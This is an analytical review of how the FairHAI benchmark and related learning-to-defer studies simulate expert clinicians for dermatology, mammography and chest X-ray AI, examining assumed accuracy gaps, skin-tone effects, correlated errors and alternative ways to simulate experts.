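Emergency staff often have to judge skin problems when no dermatologist is available. In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained software on photographs from two Korean emergency departments to distinguish urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis (a bacterial infection). They then tested the software and nine staff members, who saw only the photographs, on 100 patients from a third hospital.

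The AI got 96% right. The three emergency specialists scored 95% to 99%, the three residents 90% to 97%, and the three physician assistant nurses 73% to 75%. The gap (clinician score minus AI score) was −1 to +3 percentage points for specialists, −6 to +1 for residents and −23 to −21 for the nurses.

These scores are high because the test was easy. There were only three possible answers, and 64 of the 100 patients had urticaria, so always answering urticaria would have scored 64%. The researchers chose clear, well-centred photographs and left out similar-looking conditions such as contact dermatitis. In a real emergency department, the software would have to put a patient with dermatitis into one of its three categories.

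Staff and software mostly made mistakes on different images. The AI misread four, and the nine members of staff, working without help, got 35 of their 36 readings of those four right. This is promising for a system that defers to people, but it is hard to know which images to defer. If the software had deferred every image on which its confidence was below 80%, it would have deferred six, including two of the four it misread. One of the other two was a case of shingles that it had labelled as urticaria with 100% confidence.

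### Experience

In four of these comparisons, the least and the most experienced readers were measured against AI on the same task.

| Comparison | Measure | Least experienced | Gap | Most experienced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues, pooled | Sensitivity for skin cancer | Generalists | −27.9 | Expert dermatologists | −2.1 |
| Menzies, in clinics | Sensitivity for melanoma | Novices | −9.1 | Experts | +10.9 |
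| Anriot and colleagues, best AI | Accuracy, nine categories | Under 1 year | −13.1 | Over 10 years | +2.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Accuracy, three conditions | Physician assistant nurses | −23 to −21 | Emergency specialists | −1 to +3 |

The gap between clinicians and AI varies by 15 to 26 points with the clinician's experience, several times more than the 3 points that the FairHAI benchmark allows between its AI and its simulated clinicians. Simulating a dermatologist as slightly better than the AI is realistic for a senior specialist, but junior doctors and generalists usually do worse than the AI.

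### Skin tone

Public image collections contain few pictures of dark skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, reports this for the ISIC archive and HAM10000. HAM10000 is a collection of about 10,000 dermoscopic images that researchers also use to simulate experts. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology AI on a more varied set of clinical photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the software did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on suitable images narrowed the difference. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pools later studies and finds that the AI's AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin.

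Clinicians do worse on dark skin too. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed 364 photographs of 46 diseases, mostly inflammatory ones, to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. Dermatologists' first diagnoses were correct 5 percentage points less often on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care physicians' were correct 3 points less often. When the researchers accepted a correct answer among any of three suggested diagnoses, primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients did 7 points worse on dark skin.

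*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in three and no different in two. Some conditions, such as the fungal infection tinea versicolor, were easier to recognise on dark skin, perhaps because the change in pigment is more obvious. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies took place where most patients have darker skin.

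How skin tone affects the gap depends on the AI. Groh's team built software whose accuracy was similar across skin tones, while dermatologists did worse on dark skin, so moving from light to dark skin would shift the gap by about 5 points in the software's favour. Software like that in Daneshjou's study would shift it less, or in the opposite direction. The size of such a shift is unknown because one literature measures AI by AUC and the other measures doctors by the share of correct diagnoses.

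Skin tone is also hard to record. Many studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, an October 2026 review, points out that the scale was never meant to measure skin tone in general. Clinicians' familiarity with the patients may also matter. Salinas and colleagues include a study by Minagawa's team in which 30 Japanese dermatologists were 88% accurate on images from a Japanese hospital and 77% accurate on images from the ISIC archive. The AI was 94% accurate on both, so the gap was −6 percentage points on the Japanese images and −17 on the ISIC images.

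### Why dermatologists score far below 98%

If software was 95% accurate in its developers' own test, adding 3 points produces a simulated dermatologist who is 98% accurate. Real dermatologists are much less accurate when they have to name a diagnosis.

| Readers | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 experts, Tschandl and colleagues | Seven categories, dermoscopic image only | 63% |
| Experts, Anriot and colleagues | Nine categories, with photograph and patient details | 74% |
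| Dermatologists, Groh and colleagues | 46 diseases, no list to choose from | 27% |

One reason is the mix of cases. Researchers often limit the number of ordinary moles so that they can test rarer diagnoses properly. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, which introduced PanDerm, each batch of ten images in a reader test had three moles, two melanomas and one image from each of five other categories. Suppose a dermatologist recognises 90% of moles and 60% of everything else. Their expected accuracy on that batch is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. If two thirds of the lesions were moles, it would be 80%. Even a dermatologist who recognised every mole would need to recognise 94% of the other lesions to reach 98% accuracy on that second mix.

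Case mix also affects AI models. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) studied a model that moved from telemedicine cases to photographs taken by patients and by clinic staff. They pointed to the different mix of conditions as an explanation for its weaker results.

The lesions in these tests are also harder to diagnose than average. Doctors biopsy the ones they are unsure about, so a collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses contains many that a specialist had already found difficult. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 78.6% and specificity of 75.2% for dermatologists, compared with 87% and 91% in a 2008 meta-analysis. They suggest that the older studies included more obvious melanomas and more straightforward benign lesions, so the lower figures do not necessarily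 mean that dermatologists in the later studies were less skilled.

A single picture also leaves out much of what a dermatologist would use, and asking more dermatologists doesn't make up for the missing information. In Groh's study, individual dermatologists' first diagnoses were right 27% of the time, and the group's most common first diagnosis was right for only 48% of the photographs.

The figures near 98% in this literature measure something else. The 98.8% in Maron's study is the AI's specificity with five options, where random guessing would give 80%. Lee's software scored 98% on 600 images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data. It chose among only three answers, and the team had used the same images to select the final version of the model.

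## Turning a published gap into a simulated expert's accuracy

Zhang and colleagues assigned 98% accuracy to the simulated clinicians who read skin images in their FairHAI benchmark, far above what dermatologists achieved in the skin studies. They calculated that figure by combining a published gap between clinicians and AI with their own AI's error rate. Any team with an AI and a dataset but no clinicians to read the images could do the same, so the reasoning is worth checking.

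### How FairHAI works

FairHAI tests systems that share cases between AI and clinicians. It scores them on accuracy and on how evenly they serve different patient groups, at several levels of clinician involvement. Zhang and colleagues used four public image collections and reduced each to a yes-or-no question.

| Collection | Images | Question | Share positive | Patient groups | Accuracy of simulated clinician |
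|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 9,948 skin lesions | Malignant? | 14.5% | Men, women | 98% |
| CMMD | 5,152 mammograms | Cancer? | 50.7% | Up to 55, over 55 | 92%, 98% |
| CheXpert | 222,793 chest X-rays | Any finding? | 90.0% | Men, women | 95% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 chest X-rays | Any finding? | 60.0% | White, non-White | 95% |

The team also used the benchmark to test their own system, PecMan. They first train an image model, the backbone, on all the patients, giving extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose results differ most from the average. They then fit a small classifier for each patient group on top of the backbone. Finally, they train a gate, which selects the group classifiers, the clinician or both for each image, and a consolidator, which merges the selected answers into one. PecMan does not need to know which group a new patient belongs to. The simulated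 clinician's answers help train the gate and the consolidator and also count towards the final score.

Zhang and colleagues set the clinicians' error rate about 3% below the backbone's, citing the external tests in Kuo's review of fracture detection. They do not report the backbone's error rate, but adding 3 points to the clinicians' rates implies that the backbone's was 5% on HAM10000, 8% on both chest collections, and 11% and 5% on the mammograms of younger and older women. The 3% must mean percentage points, because a relative reduction of 3% would only lower a 5% error rate to 4.85%.

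The argument needs five premises:

1. Clinicians make about 3 points fewer errors than AI in external tests.
2. A gap measured on fractures also holds for skin lesions, mammograms and chest X-rays.
3. A gap from external tests applies to an AI tested on images from its own collection.
4. The gap is a fixed number of points, whatever the AI's error rate.
5. Clinicians do worse on the same groups of patients as the AI does.

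### Whether clinicians really make fewer errors

In Kuo's external tests, clinicians led AI by 3 points on both sensitivity and specificity, so the accuracy gap is 3 points whatever share of patients have the condition. But the lead was not statistically significant, and a rough interval for it runs from −3 to +9 points.

If an AI has an error rate of 9%, as in those external tests, a gap of +9 percentage points gives a clinician who never makes a mistake, and a gap of −3 gives one who is wrong 12% of the time. If the AI's error rate is 5%, the clinician's could be anywhere from 0 to 8%.

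Other fracture reviews leave the size of the gap uncertain. The pooled results in *Artificial Intelligence in Pelvic Fracture Diagnosis and Outcome Prediction* suggest that AI matches expert clinicians on pelvic X-rays, but the reviewers warn that few of the studies had an external test. A gap of zero would put the simulated dermatologist's accuracy at 95% instead of 98%.

### From fractures to skin, breast and chest

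Gaps from different studies need a common unit before anyone can compare them with the 3 points. Turning the earlier accuracy formula round gives a reader's error rate on a yes-or-no question:

error = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the clinician's error rate from the AI's gives the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = prevalence × sensitivity gap + (1 − prevalence) × specificity gap

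The table applies the second formula to studies from earlier sections, using the share of positive images in each FairHAI collection.

| Collection | Source of the gap | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Salinas and colleagues, expert dermatologists | −2.1 | −4.0 | −3.7 |
| CMMD | Kelly and colleagues, first reader | −10.4 | +0.9 | −4.8 |
| CMMD | Leibig and colleagues, new sites | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
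| CheXpert | Radiology fellowship exam | +0.5 | +12.1 | +1.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Radiology fellowship exam | +0.5 | +12.1 | +5.1 |

For chest X-rays, a gap of 3 points is a reasonable guess because the two results lie on either side of 3, although the exam covered the whole body and its images were probably harder than average. For mammograms, studies disagree on whether clinicians or AI are more accurate. For skin lesions, the gap favors the AI, so if the AI has an error rate of 5%, the simulated dermatologist's would be about 8.7%, more than four times the 2% in FairHAI.

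### What dermatologists would score on HAM10000

The first formula also gives a check that does not involve the AI. In HAM10000, 1,438 of 9,948 images are malignant, a prevalence of 14.5%. At that prevalence, the formula gives an error rate of about 24% for the expert dermatologists in the pooled dermoscopy studies (0.145 × 0.158 + 0.855 × 0.256 = 0.242).

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate on HAM10000's mix | Accuracy |
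|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairHAI's simulated clinician | 98% | 98% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Dermatologists, 2008 meta-analysis | 87% | 91% | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Anyone who always answers "benign" | 0% | 100% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Expert dermatologists, Salinas and colleagues | 84.2% | 74.4% | 24.2% | 75.8% |
| Dermatologists in clinics, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues | 78.6% | 75.2% | 24.3% | 75.7% |

In both recent reviews, always answering "benign" would be more accurate than the dermatologists, although it would miss every cancer. Simulating the dermatologists from their 76% accuracy alone would also be a mistake, because accuracy does not determine how many of the errors are false alarms, and most of them should be.

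The pooled figures probably understate how accurate dermatologists would be on this collection. The studies favoured difficult lesions, while most HAM10000 images show ordinary moles, which dermatologists would mostly recognise as benign. But even with perfect specificity, experts who miss 15.8% of the cancers would misclassify 2.3% of all the images, so their accuracy would be 97.7%.

The labels are another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues prepared the images as in *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), an earlier fairness benchmark that counts basal cell carcinoma as benign. Basal cell carcinoma is the most common skin cancer, and about 5% of the HAM10000 images show it. A dermatologist who correctly called these images malignant would be marked wrong on each one and could score no more than about 95%. The simulated clinician avoids this problem because it starts from the collection's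 labels, whatever they are.

### An external gap on an internal test

The AI in FairHAI was almost certainly tested internally. Zhang and colleagues do not report how they divided the images, but Zong and colleagues split HAM10000 and the two chest collections at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as FairHAI, used the same proportions for most of its collections.

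In the internal tests of Kuo's review, the gap was about zero. If the AI was also tested internally, applying that gap would give the simulated clinicians the same accuracy as the AI. The implied error rates put that accuracy at 95% on skin images, 92% on chest X-rays, and 89% and 95% on mammograms. If half the skin images went to a clinician at random, the system's accuracy would rise by 1.5 points with the external gap and would not change with the internal one.

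A random split may also overstate the AI's accuracy more than usual on HAM10000. Zong and colleagues list the number of patients in that collection as unknown, while for the chest collections they kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. In HAM10000, one picture of a patient's skin could end up in the training set and another in the test set, and the AI would do better on the second because it had seen the first.

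FairHAI already contains most of what is needed for an external test. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from different hospitals and can be used for the same diagnostic question, and Zong and colleagues trained models on one and tested them on the other. A team that did this with its own backbone could subtract an external gap from an external error rate. That would fix the mismatch for chest X-rays, although the gap would still come from fracture studies.

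### Points, proportions and odds

In the external tests Kuo reports, clinicians missed 6% of fractures and the AI missed 9%. The clinicians' miss rate was 3 percentage points lower, or a third lower. Applied to another AI, these two descriptions give a simulated expert the same miss rate only if that AI also misses 9%.

A third option is to use odds, as in the hip fracture review by Lex and colleagues, where the AI's odds of error were 0.79 times the clinicians'. Dividing the AI's odds by 0.79 gives the clinicians' odds. For an AI error rate of 5%, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.0666, or a clinician error rate of 6.2%.

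| Rule | AI error 2% | AI error 5% | AI error 9% | AI error 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3 points | −1% | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| Cut errors by a third | 1.3% | 3.3% | 6% | 13.3% |
| Kuo's internal gap, about zero | 2% | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Divide the odds by 0.79 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 11.1% | 24.0% |

Subtracting a fixed 3 points from the AI's error rate to simulate a clinician fails when the AI's error rate is below 3%, because the result is negative. It also exaggerates the clinician's lead as the AI improves. The simulated clinician makes two thirds as many errors as the AI when the AI's error rate is 9%, two fifths as many at 5%, and none at 3%. The fracture studies give no evidence that clinicians are perfect on images that AI usually reads correctly.

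Cutting errors by a third avoids both problems but is no better supported, because Kuo's review reports only an average gap, not how it changes with the AI's error rate. The odds rule comes from a fairer comparison, since the AI and the staff-level clinicians read the same hip X-rays. When the AI's error rate is 5%, the rule's interval of 0.48 to 1.31 gives a clinician error rate between 3.9% and 9.9%, which is above FairHAI's 2%.

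The rules produce experts with noticeably different accuracy. If the team held out a tenth of HAM10000 for testing, the test set has about 995 images. The simulated clinician would get 20 of these wrong under the first rule, 33 under the second, 50 with the internal gap and 62 with the odds rule.

### Whether clinicians share the AI's weak groups

On three of the four collections, the simulated clinician is equally accurate for both groups of patients. On mammograms, it is 92% accurate for women aged 55 or under and 98% accurate for older women. These figures would follow if the backbone's error rate was 6 points higher for the younger women and the team subtracted 3 points from each group's error rate.

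Whether clinicians would have the same weakness depends on its cause. Zong and colleagues list several reasons why AI does worse on some groups:

- The training data may contain too few patients from a group. Clinicians only share this problem if they have seen few such patients themselves.
- The AI may learn a shortcut, such as the marks that dermatologists draw on the skin near suspicious lesions. A clinician knows what the marks are for.
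- The labels may be less reliable for some groups. A radiologist who relabelled part of CheXpert found far more wrong labels in some groups than in others. Bad labels lower everyone's measured accuracy, even when the reader is right.
- The images may simply be harder to read, as when a lesion has little contrast with darker skin. Clinicians probably share much of this difficulty.

For mammograms, the last cause makes it plausible that clinicians share the AI's weakness, because younger women tend to have denser breasts and dense tissue hides tumours from people as well as software. But the weakness may not be the same size in both. By the implied error rates, the AI makes about twice as many errors on younger women as on older women (11% and 5%), while the simulated clinician makes four times as many (8% and 2%). The simulated clinician is more uneven in relative terms because its error rates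 come from subtracting three percentage points from each of the AI's. Cutting both of the AI's error rates by a third instead would keep the ratio the same.

The choice of groups also matters. On HAM10000, an ordinary model trained by Zong and colleagues had an AUC gap of about 3 points between the sexes and about 15 points between age groups. Equal accuracy for men and women is therefore a fairly mild assumption, but equal accuracy across age groups would need evidence.

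### The human-only end of the curve

Zhang and colleagues score each system at different levels of coverage, the share of cases that the AI handles without a clinician. At 100% coverage the AI decides every case, and at 0% the clinicians do. The main score is the area under the curve that plots AUC against coverage.

The simulated clinician answers only yes or no, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Flipping each label with the same probability makes both 98% on HAM10000, apart from random variation. The AUC at the human-only end of the curve is therefore also 98%, which is the accuracy the team chose for the simulated clinician.

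The human-only result also affects the scores of methods that never use a clinician. These methods have only one result, at 100% coverage, so Zhang and colleagues paired it with the human-only result to get an area. If they joined the two points with a straight line, the area is the average of the two AUCs. Masroor and colleagues' fairness method, FairDi, scored 95.9 on HAM10000. With a human-only AUC of 98, its own AUC would then be about 93.8.

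The next table shows three of these scores on HAM10000, recalculated with less accurate clinicians. Ordinary training is the benchmark's baseline, and FIS is the training method the team also used for PecMan's backbone.

| Simulated clinician | AUC at the human-only end | Ordinary training | FIS | FairDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairHAI, 98% accurate | 98.0 | 91.3 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| Internal gap, 95% accurate | 95.0 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
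| Sensitivity 84.2%, specificity 74.4% | 79.3 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The scores fall by as much as 9 points, but the order of the methods and the gaps between them stay the same. Half of every score comes from the simulated clinician, so FairDi's 4.6-point lead over ordinary training means the two AI models themselves differ by about 9 points.

The direction of the curve changes with the clinician's assumed accuracy. At 98, the clinician is more accurate than every AI in the table, so a system improves as it hands over more cases. At 79.3, handing over cases at random makes FairDi worse. FairHAI therefore cannot show whether involving clinicians improves diagnosis, because the result depends largely on the accuracy it assumes.

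The fairness score also depends on this assumption. Equity-scaled AUC divides the overall AUC by 1 plus the average distance between each group's AUC and the overall one. On HAM10000, the simulated clinician is equally accurate for men and women, so its score equals its AUC. On mammograms, its AUC is about 93.6 overall, 92 for younger women and 98 for older ones. The average distance is 3 points (0.03), so the score is 93.6 ÷ 1.03 = 90.9. If the simulated clinician had been equally accurate for both age groups, every method's human-only score would have been 2.7 points higher.

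### Working back to the AI's error rate

The published AUCs can also be used to test whether the simulated clinicians are about 3 points better than the AI. If FIS stands in for the backbone, reversing the average gives the AI's AUC on each collection. On HAM10000 this gives 0.925, close to the 0.93 that Masroor and colleagues report for a very similar backbone.

An AUC does not determine an accuracy by itself, but it can be roughly converted to one by assuming that the AI's scores for healthy and diseased images form two bell curves of equal width and that the team chose the threshold with the fewest errors.

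| Collection | AI's AUC, worked back | AI's accuracy, estimated | Plus 3 points | FairHAI's clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.925 | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| CMMD | 0.876 | 79% | 82% | 94% |
| CheXpert | 0.877 | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.876 | 80% | 83% | 95% |

Only CheXpert fits the rule, and an AI that always reported a finding would already be 90% accurate on it. On MIMIC-CXR and the mammograms, the simulated clinician seems to be about 15 points more accurate than the AI.

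The conversion is crude, but the mismatch on MIMIC-CXR does not depend on the bell curves. About 60% of the dataset's images are positive, so an AI with an 8% error rate has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to at least 180%. Its AUC is then at least 0.90, unless its ROC curve has dents in it. None of the eleven methods that Zong and colleagues trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR, with race as the patient group, reached an AUC of 0.88. Zhang and colleagues may have measured the backbone's error on different images or in a different way. A reader cannot tell without the error rate itself, so a team that uses this kind of rule should publish both numbers.

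### The case for a simple simulated clinician

Zhang and colleagues describe their simulation as a controlled and reproducible setting with a "plausible but simplified gap" between expert and AI, and they write that the symmetric errors should not be taken as a claim about how clinicians behave. They list the benchmark's neglect of clinicians' varied expertise and biases as a limitation, and they want future tests with real readers.

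There were also few alternatives to simulation. The four collections hold more than 600,000 images, and PecMan needs a clinician's answer for both the training and test images. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes simulating those answers as the current standard in the field. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which covers systems that outline organs and lesions, also relies on synthetic experts, but it gives them separate accuracies for different regions of the image and adds tests with real clinicians' annotations.

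The best argument for FairHAI is that it tests every method with the same simulated clinician. This is a good defence for systems that either decide a case or pass it to the clinician. The clinician is equally accurate on every case, so at a given coverage the cases passed on should add about the same to each system's accuracy. The ranking then depends on how accurate each AI is on the cases it keeps, and it would probably be the same whether the clinician was 90% or 98% accurate.

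The defence is weaker for PecMan because it can combine the clinician's answer with the AI's. A clinician who is 98% accurate leaves two errors per 100 cases for the AI to correct, while one who is 76% accurate leaves 24. Combining answers could therefore be more valuable with a less accurate clinician, or it could work less well if the consolidator has learned to rely on the clinician. PecMan scored 97.6 on HAM10000, against 94.6 for LECODU, the best of the other systems that involve a clinician. That 3-point lead is evidence for PecMan only when the clinician is nearly perfect. How the lead would change with a less accurate clinician also depends on whether the clinician and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases.

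Rerunning the comparison with several simulated clinicians would answer much of this. On HAM10000, for example, three could have error rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, and a fourth could have sensitivity and specificity set separately to match a dermatologist's. Simulating each clinician only requires flipping different labels, but the systems that learn from those labels need retraining each time. Retraining should be quick on the smaller collections, since Masroor and colleagues trained FairDi on HAM10000 in about 40 minutes with a single graphics card.

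## Deciding which cases the simulated expert gets wrong

A simulated expert's error rate determines how many cases it gets wrong, but not which ones. In a system that divides cases between an AI and a clinician, which cases the expert gets wrong can matter more than the error rate.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and the expert on 70. A perfect allocator would send each image to whichever is right, so it would fail only on images that both get wrong.

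| Where the expert's 70 errors fall | Images both get wrong | Perfect allocator's error rate | Error rate if a random half goes to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the AI's errors | 0 | 0% | 8.5% |
| Independently of the AI's errors | 7 | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| Always on the AI's errors | 70 | 7% | 8.5% |

In the last row, the expert is right whenever the AI is right, so the allocator does no better than sending every case to the expert. Real systems perform between the perfect allocator and the random split.

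The AI and the expert will normally share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, because some images are hard for everyone. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 images are easy and 200 are hard. The AI errs on 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the expert on 2% and 27%, so their overall error rates are still 10% and 7%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 17 images, compared with 7 if their errors were independent across all the images. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a classic 1986 demonstration from software engineering, in which researchers ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

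### Flipping labels at random

The simplest method is symmetric label noise, which FairHAI uses. For each image, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flips the true label if the number is below the chosen error rate, here 0.07. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) write in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that most researchers in the field simulate experts with some form of label noise.

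Flipping labels at random ignores the image, so the simulated expert's errors are independent of the AI's. When the set includes hard images, this understates how often the two err on the same image and makes it look too easy for them to work together. Using one flip rate for diseased images and another for healthy ones gives the expert a realistic sensitivity and specificity, but errors are still random within each group.

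Random flips also leave no pattern in the expert's errors for a deferral method to learn. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the best rule is to defer an image when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the most probable diagnosis. If the expert's chance is 93% on every image, the rule becomes a single cut-off on the AI's confidence. In their chest X-ray tests, a method that estimated the expert's accuracy on each image performed the same as a plain confidence cut-off when the expert was equally accurate on all images. A benchmark with such an expert cannot test whether a system learns where its clinician is weak.

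### Accuracy that depends on one feature

Mozannar and Sontag varied the accuracy of their simulated chest X-ray expert using an existing CheXpert label that records whether the image shows support devices such as tubes. The expert was right with a probability between 70% and 100% on images with devices, and 50% or 70% on images without them. They reasoned that a patient with devices may have a medical history that is available to the expert but not to the software.

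The results depended on how much the simulated expert's accuracy varied between images. The study compared the best AUC of its proposed method with that of a rival that models the AI and the expert separately. When the expert was right 70% of the time on every image, the proposed method led by 0.003 to 0.010 across five findings. When the expert was always right on images with devices and right 70% of the time on the others, it led by 0.019 to 0.042. Researchers who design a simulated expert therefore partly determine how useful their method will look.

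The experiment does not show that radiologists do better when a tube is visible, and being right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question is the same as guessing. The pattern is also unusually easy to learn, since the software only has to detect the tube.

A single image feature can raise or lower the number of images that both the expert and the AI get wrong. Suppose half of the 1,000 images show devices, and the expert errs on 2% of those and 12% of the rest. If the AI errs on 4% and 16% respectively, both are wrong on about 10 images. If the AI instead errs on 16% of the images with devices and 4% of the rest, both are wrong on about 4. In both cases, the expert's overall error rate is 7% and the AI's is 10%.

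### A second model as the expert

A team can also train a second model on the same task and treat its answers as the clinician's. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, trace this method to Madras and colleagues, who gave the second model extra information to represent what only a human would know. They add that Verma and Nalisnick later built a similar expert for HAM10000, which FairHAI also uses.

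The second model's errors depend on the image, which is an improvement on random flips. But the two models use the same kind of algorithm and mostly the same data, so they tend to fail on the same images. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues rejected the method for their own dataset because it may produce "artificially large agreement". In the example with error rates of 10% and 7%, the method would push the perfect allocator's error rate from 0.7% towards 7% and make deferral look less useful than it is.

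Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed from language models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. That comparison did not involve images, but it suggests that a model is a poor stand-in for a doctor when the overlap in errors matters.

### Errors that depend on the case

FiFAR is a dataset about bank fraud, with 50 simulated analysts who review applications for accounts. Its recipe carries over to medicine. Each expert has a chance of error that varies from case to case, and the program flips the true label with that chance. Rewritten for diagnosis, the formulas are:

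chance of missing a diseased case = σ(b₁ + a × s)

chance of flagging a healthy case = σ(b₀ − a × s)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The score s is a weighted sum of the case's features, which for a mammogram could include lesion size and breast density, and it is high when the case looks healthy to this expert. The number a controls how strongly errors depend on the case, and setting it to zero returns the model to random flips with two rates. The constants b₁ and b₀ raise or lower the overall rates.

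In the 2024 paper, Alves and colleagues fixed the weights for each of nine analysts, then sampled a target for the average cost of that analyst's mistakes and solved for the two constants that would produce that target. A medical team can instead solve for the constants that produce a published sensitivity and specificity.

For example, the expert dermatologists in the pooled dermoscopy studies missed 15.8% of cancers. Suppose a third of the cancers are obvious, a third typical and a third subtle, with scores of −1, 0 and +1, and a is 2. The constant b₁ then has to be about −2.47 for the simulated expert to miss the same share.

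| Cancer | Score s | Chance that the expert misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | −1 | 1.1% |
| Typical | 0 | 7.8% |
| Subtle | +1 | 38.5% |
| Average | | 15.8% |

If the AI has the same three chances of missing a cancer as the simulated expert, about 5.1% of the cancers will be missed by both. With random flips at the same average rate, that share would be 2.5%.

The FiFAR analysts fall into four groups. The standard analysts rely on about twelve features and a fraud-detection model's score. The other three groups are variations on the standard one. One is more likely to wrongly reject older customers, one relies heavily on the model's score, and one uses fewer features. A group that relies heavily on the score would suit a simulation in which the radiologist sees the AI's output before deciding.

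The weak point is that the researchers choose the weights, so the errors look plausible but aren't based on what real clinicians get wrong. Some weights could come from a hospital's own records or from studies of missed cases. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a commercial mammography product and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The product's developers had not used these mammograms. The 15 cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that radiologists missed. If that holds more widely, cancer size should affect the AI's errors much more than the expert's.

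Twenty-six cancers are too few to set a weight reliably. Other features are hard to record, since the 14 radiologists who described these cancers agreed poorly on their appearance. No image feature will capture a reader's fatigue, which is a reason to keep some chance in the formula. Teams should avoid building the score s from the AI's own confidence, because that makes the same images hard for both the AI and the simulated expert.

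Researchers who have several people's answers for every image can skip the formula and draw the expert's answer at random from those. Mozannar and Sontag did this for a set of everyday photographs with about fifty people's answers per image. Their simulated expert therefore tended to be wrong on the images people found hard, and was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

### Experts who outline organs

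When software outlines an organ or tumour instead of giving a yes or no, a system can pass single regions of the image to a clinician. *DeferredSeg* simulates each expert for this task with separate accuracies for the inside of the organ, the background and the boundary. These are 92%, 98% and 98% for its best expert, and 75%, 95% and 90% for its weakest.

All three of the paper's standard experts are more accurate at the boundary than inside the organ. According to the paper, segmentation software tends to be unreliable at fuzzy boundaries, so these experts are strong in the areas where the software needs help. But real clinicians may well have trouble with the same boundaries.

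The researchers also tested the system with outlines that clinicians had drawn. The table compares the gains in Dice score (a measure of overlap between outlines) when the system could defer to one expert.

| Organ | Gain with a simulated expert | Gain with a real clinician's outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 10.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Liver | 2.4 and 6.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Kidney | 3.4 and 3.5 points | 3.8 points |

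Across tasks, the gains ranged from 2.4 to 31.8 points with simulated experts and from 0.4 to 3.8 points with real ones. The images came from different collections, so the experts do not account for all of the difference. The simulated gain can be close to the real one, as it was for the kidney, but the reference outlines for the real kidney and liver scans were made by merging the same clinicians' drawings, which favours the clinician.

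### What kappa measures

The direct way to measure overlap is to have clinicians and the AI read the same cases and count four outcomes: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the AI wrong, and both wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose this as a routine check before a hospital adopts a language model, and note that, to their knowledge, current reporting standards do not ask for it. Many papers on imaging give Cohen's kappa instead, which measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

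kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each reader says yes. If both say yes half the time, they would agree on half the cases by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Kappa is a poor guide to shared errors because two readers also agree when both are right. The next table uses the AI with a 10% error rate and the expert with 7%, and assumes that each is as accurate on diseased images as on healthy ones.

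| Images both get wrong, of 1,000 | Share of images diseased | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83.0% | 0.66 |
| 7 | 50% | 84.4% | 0.69 |
| 70 | 50% | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| 7 | 10% | 84.4% | 0.44 |

Kappa rises by only 0.03 when the readers' errors go from not overlapping at all to being independent. It falls by 0.25 when the proportion of diseased images drops from 50% to 10%, even though the readers have the same number of errors in common as before.

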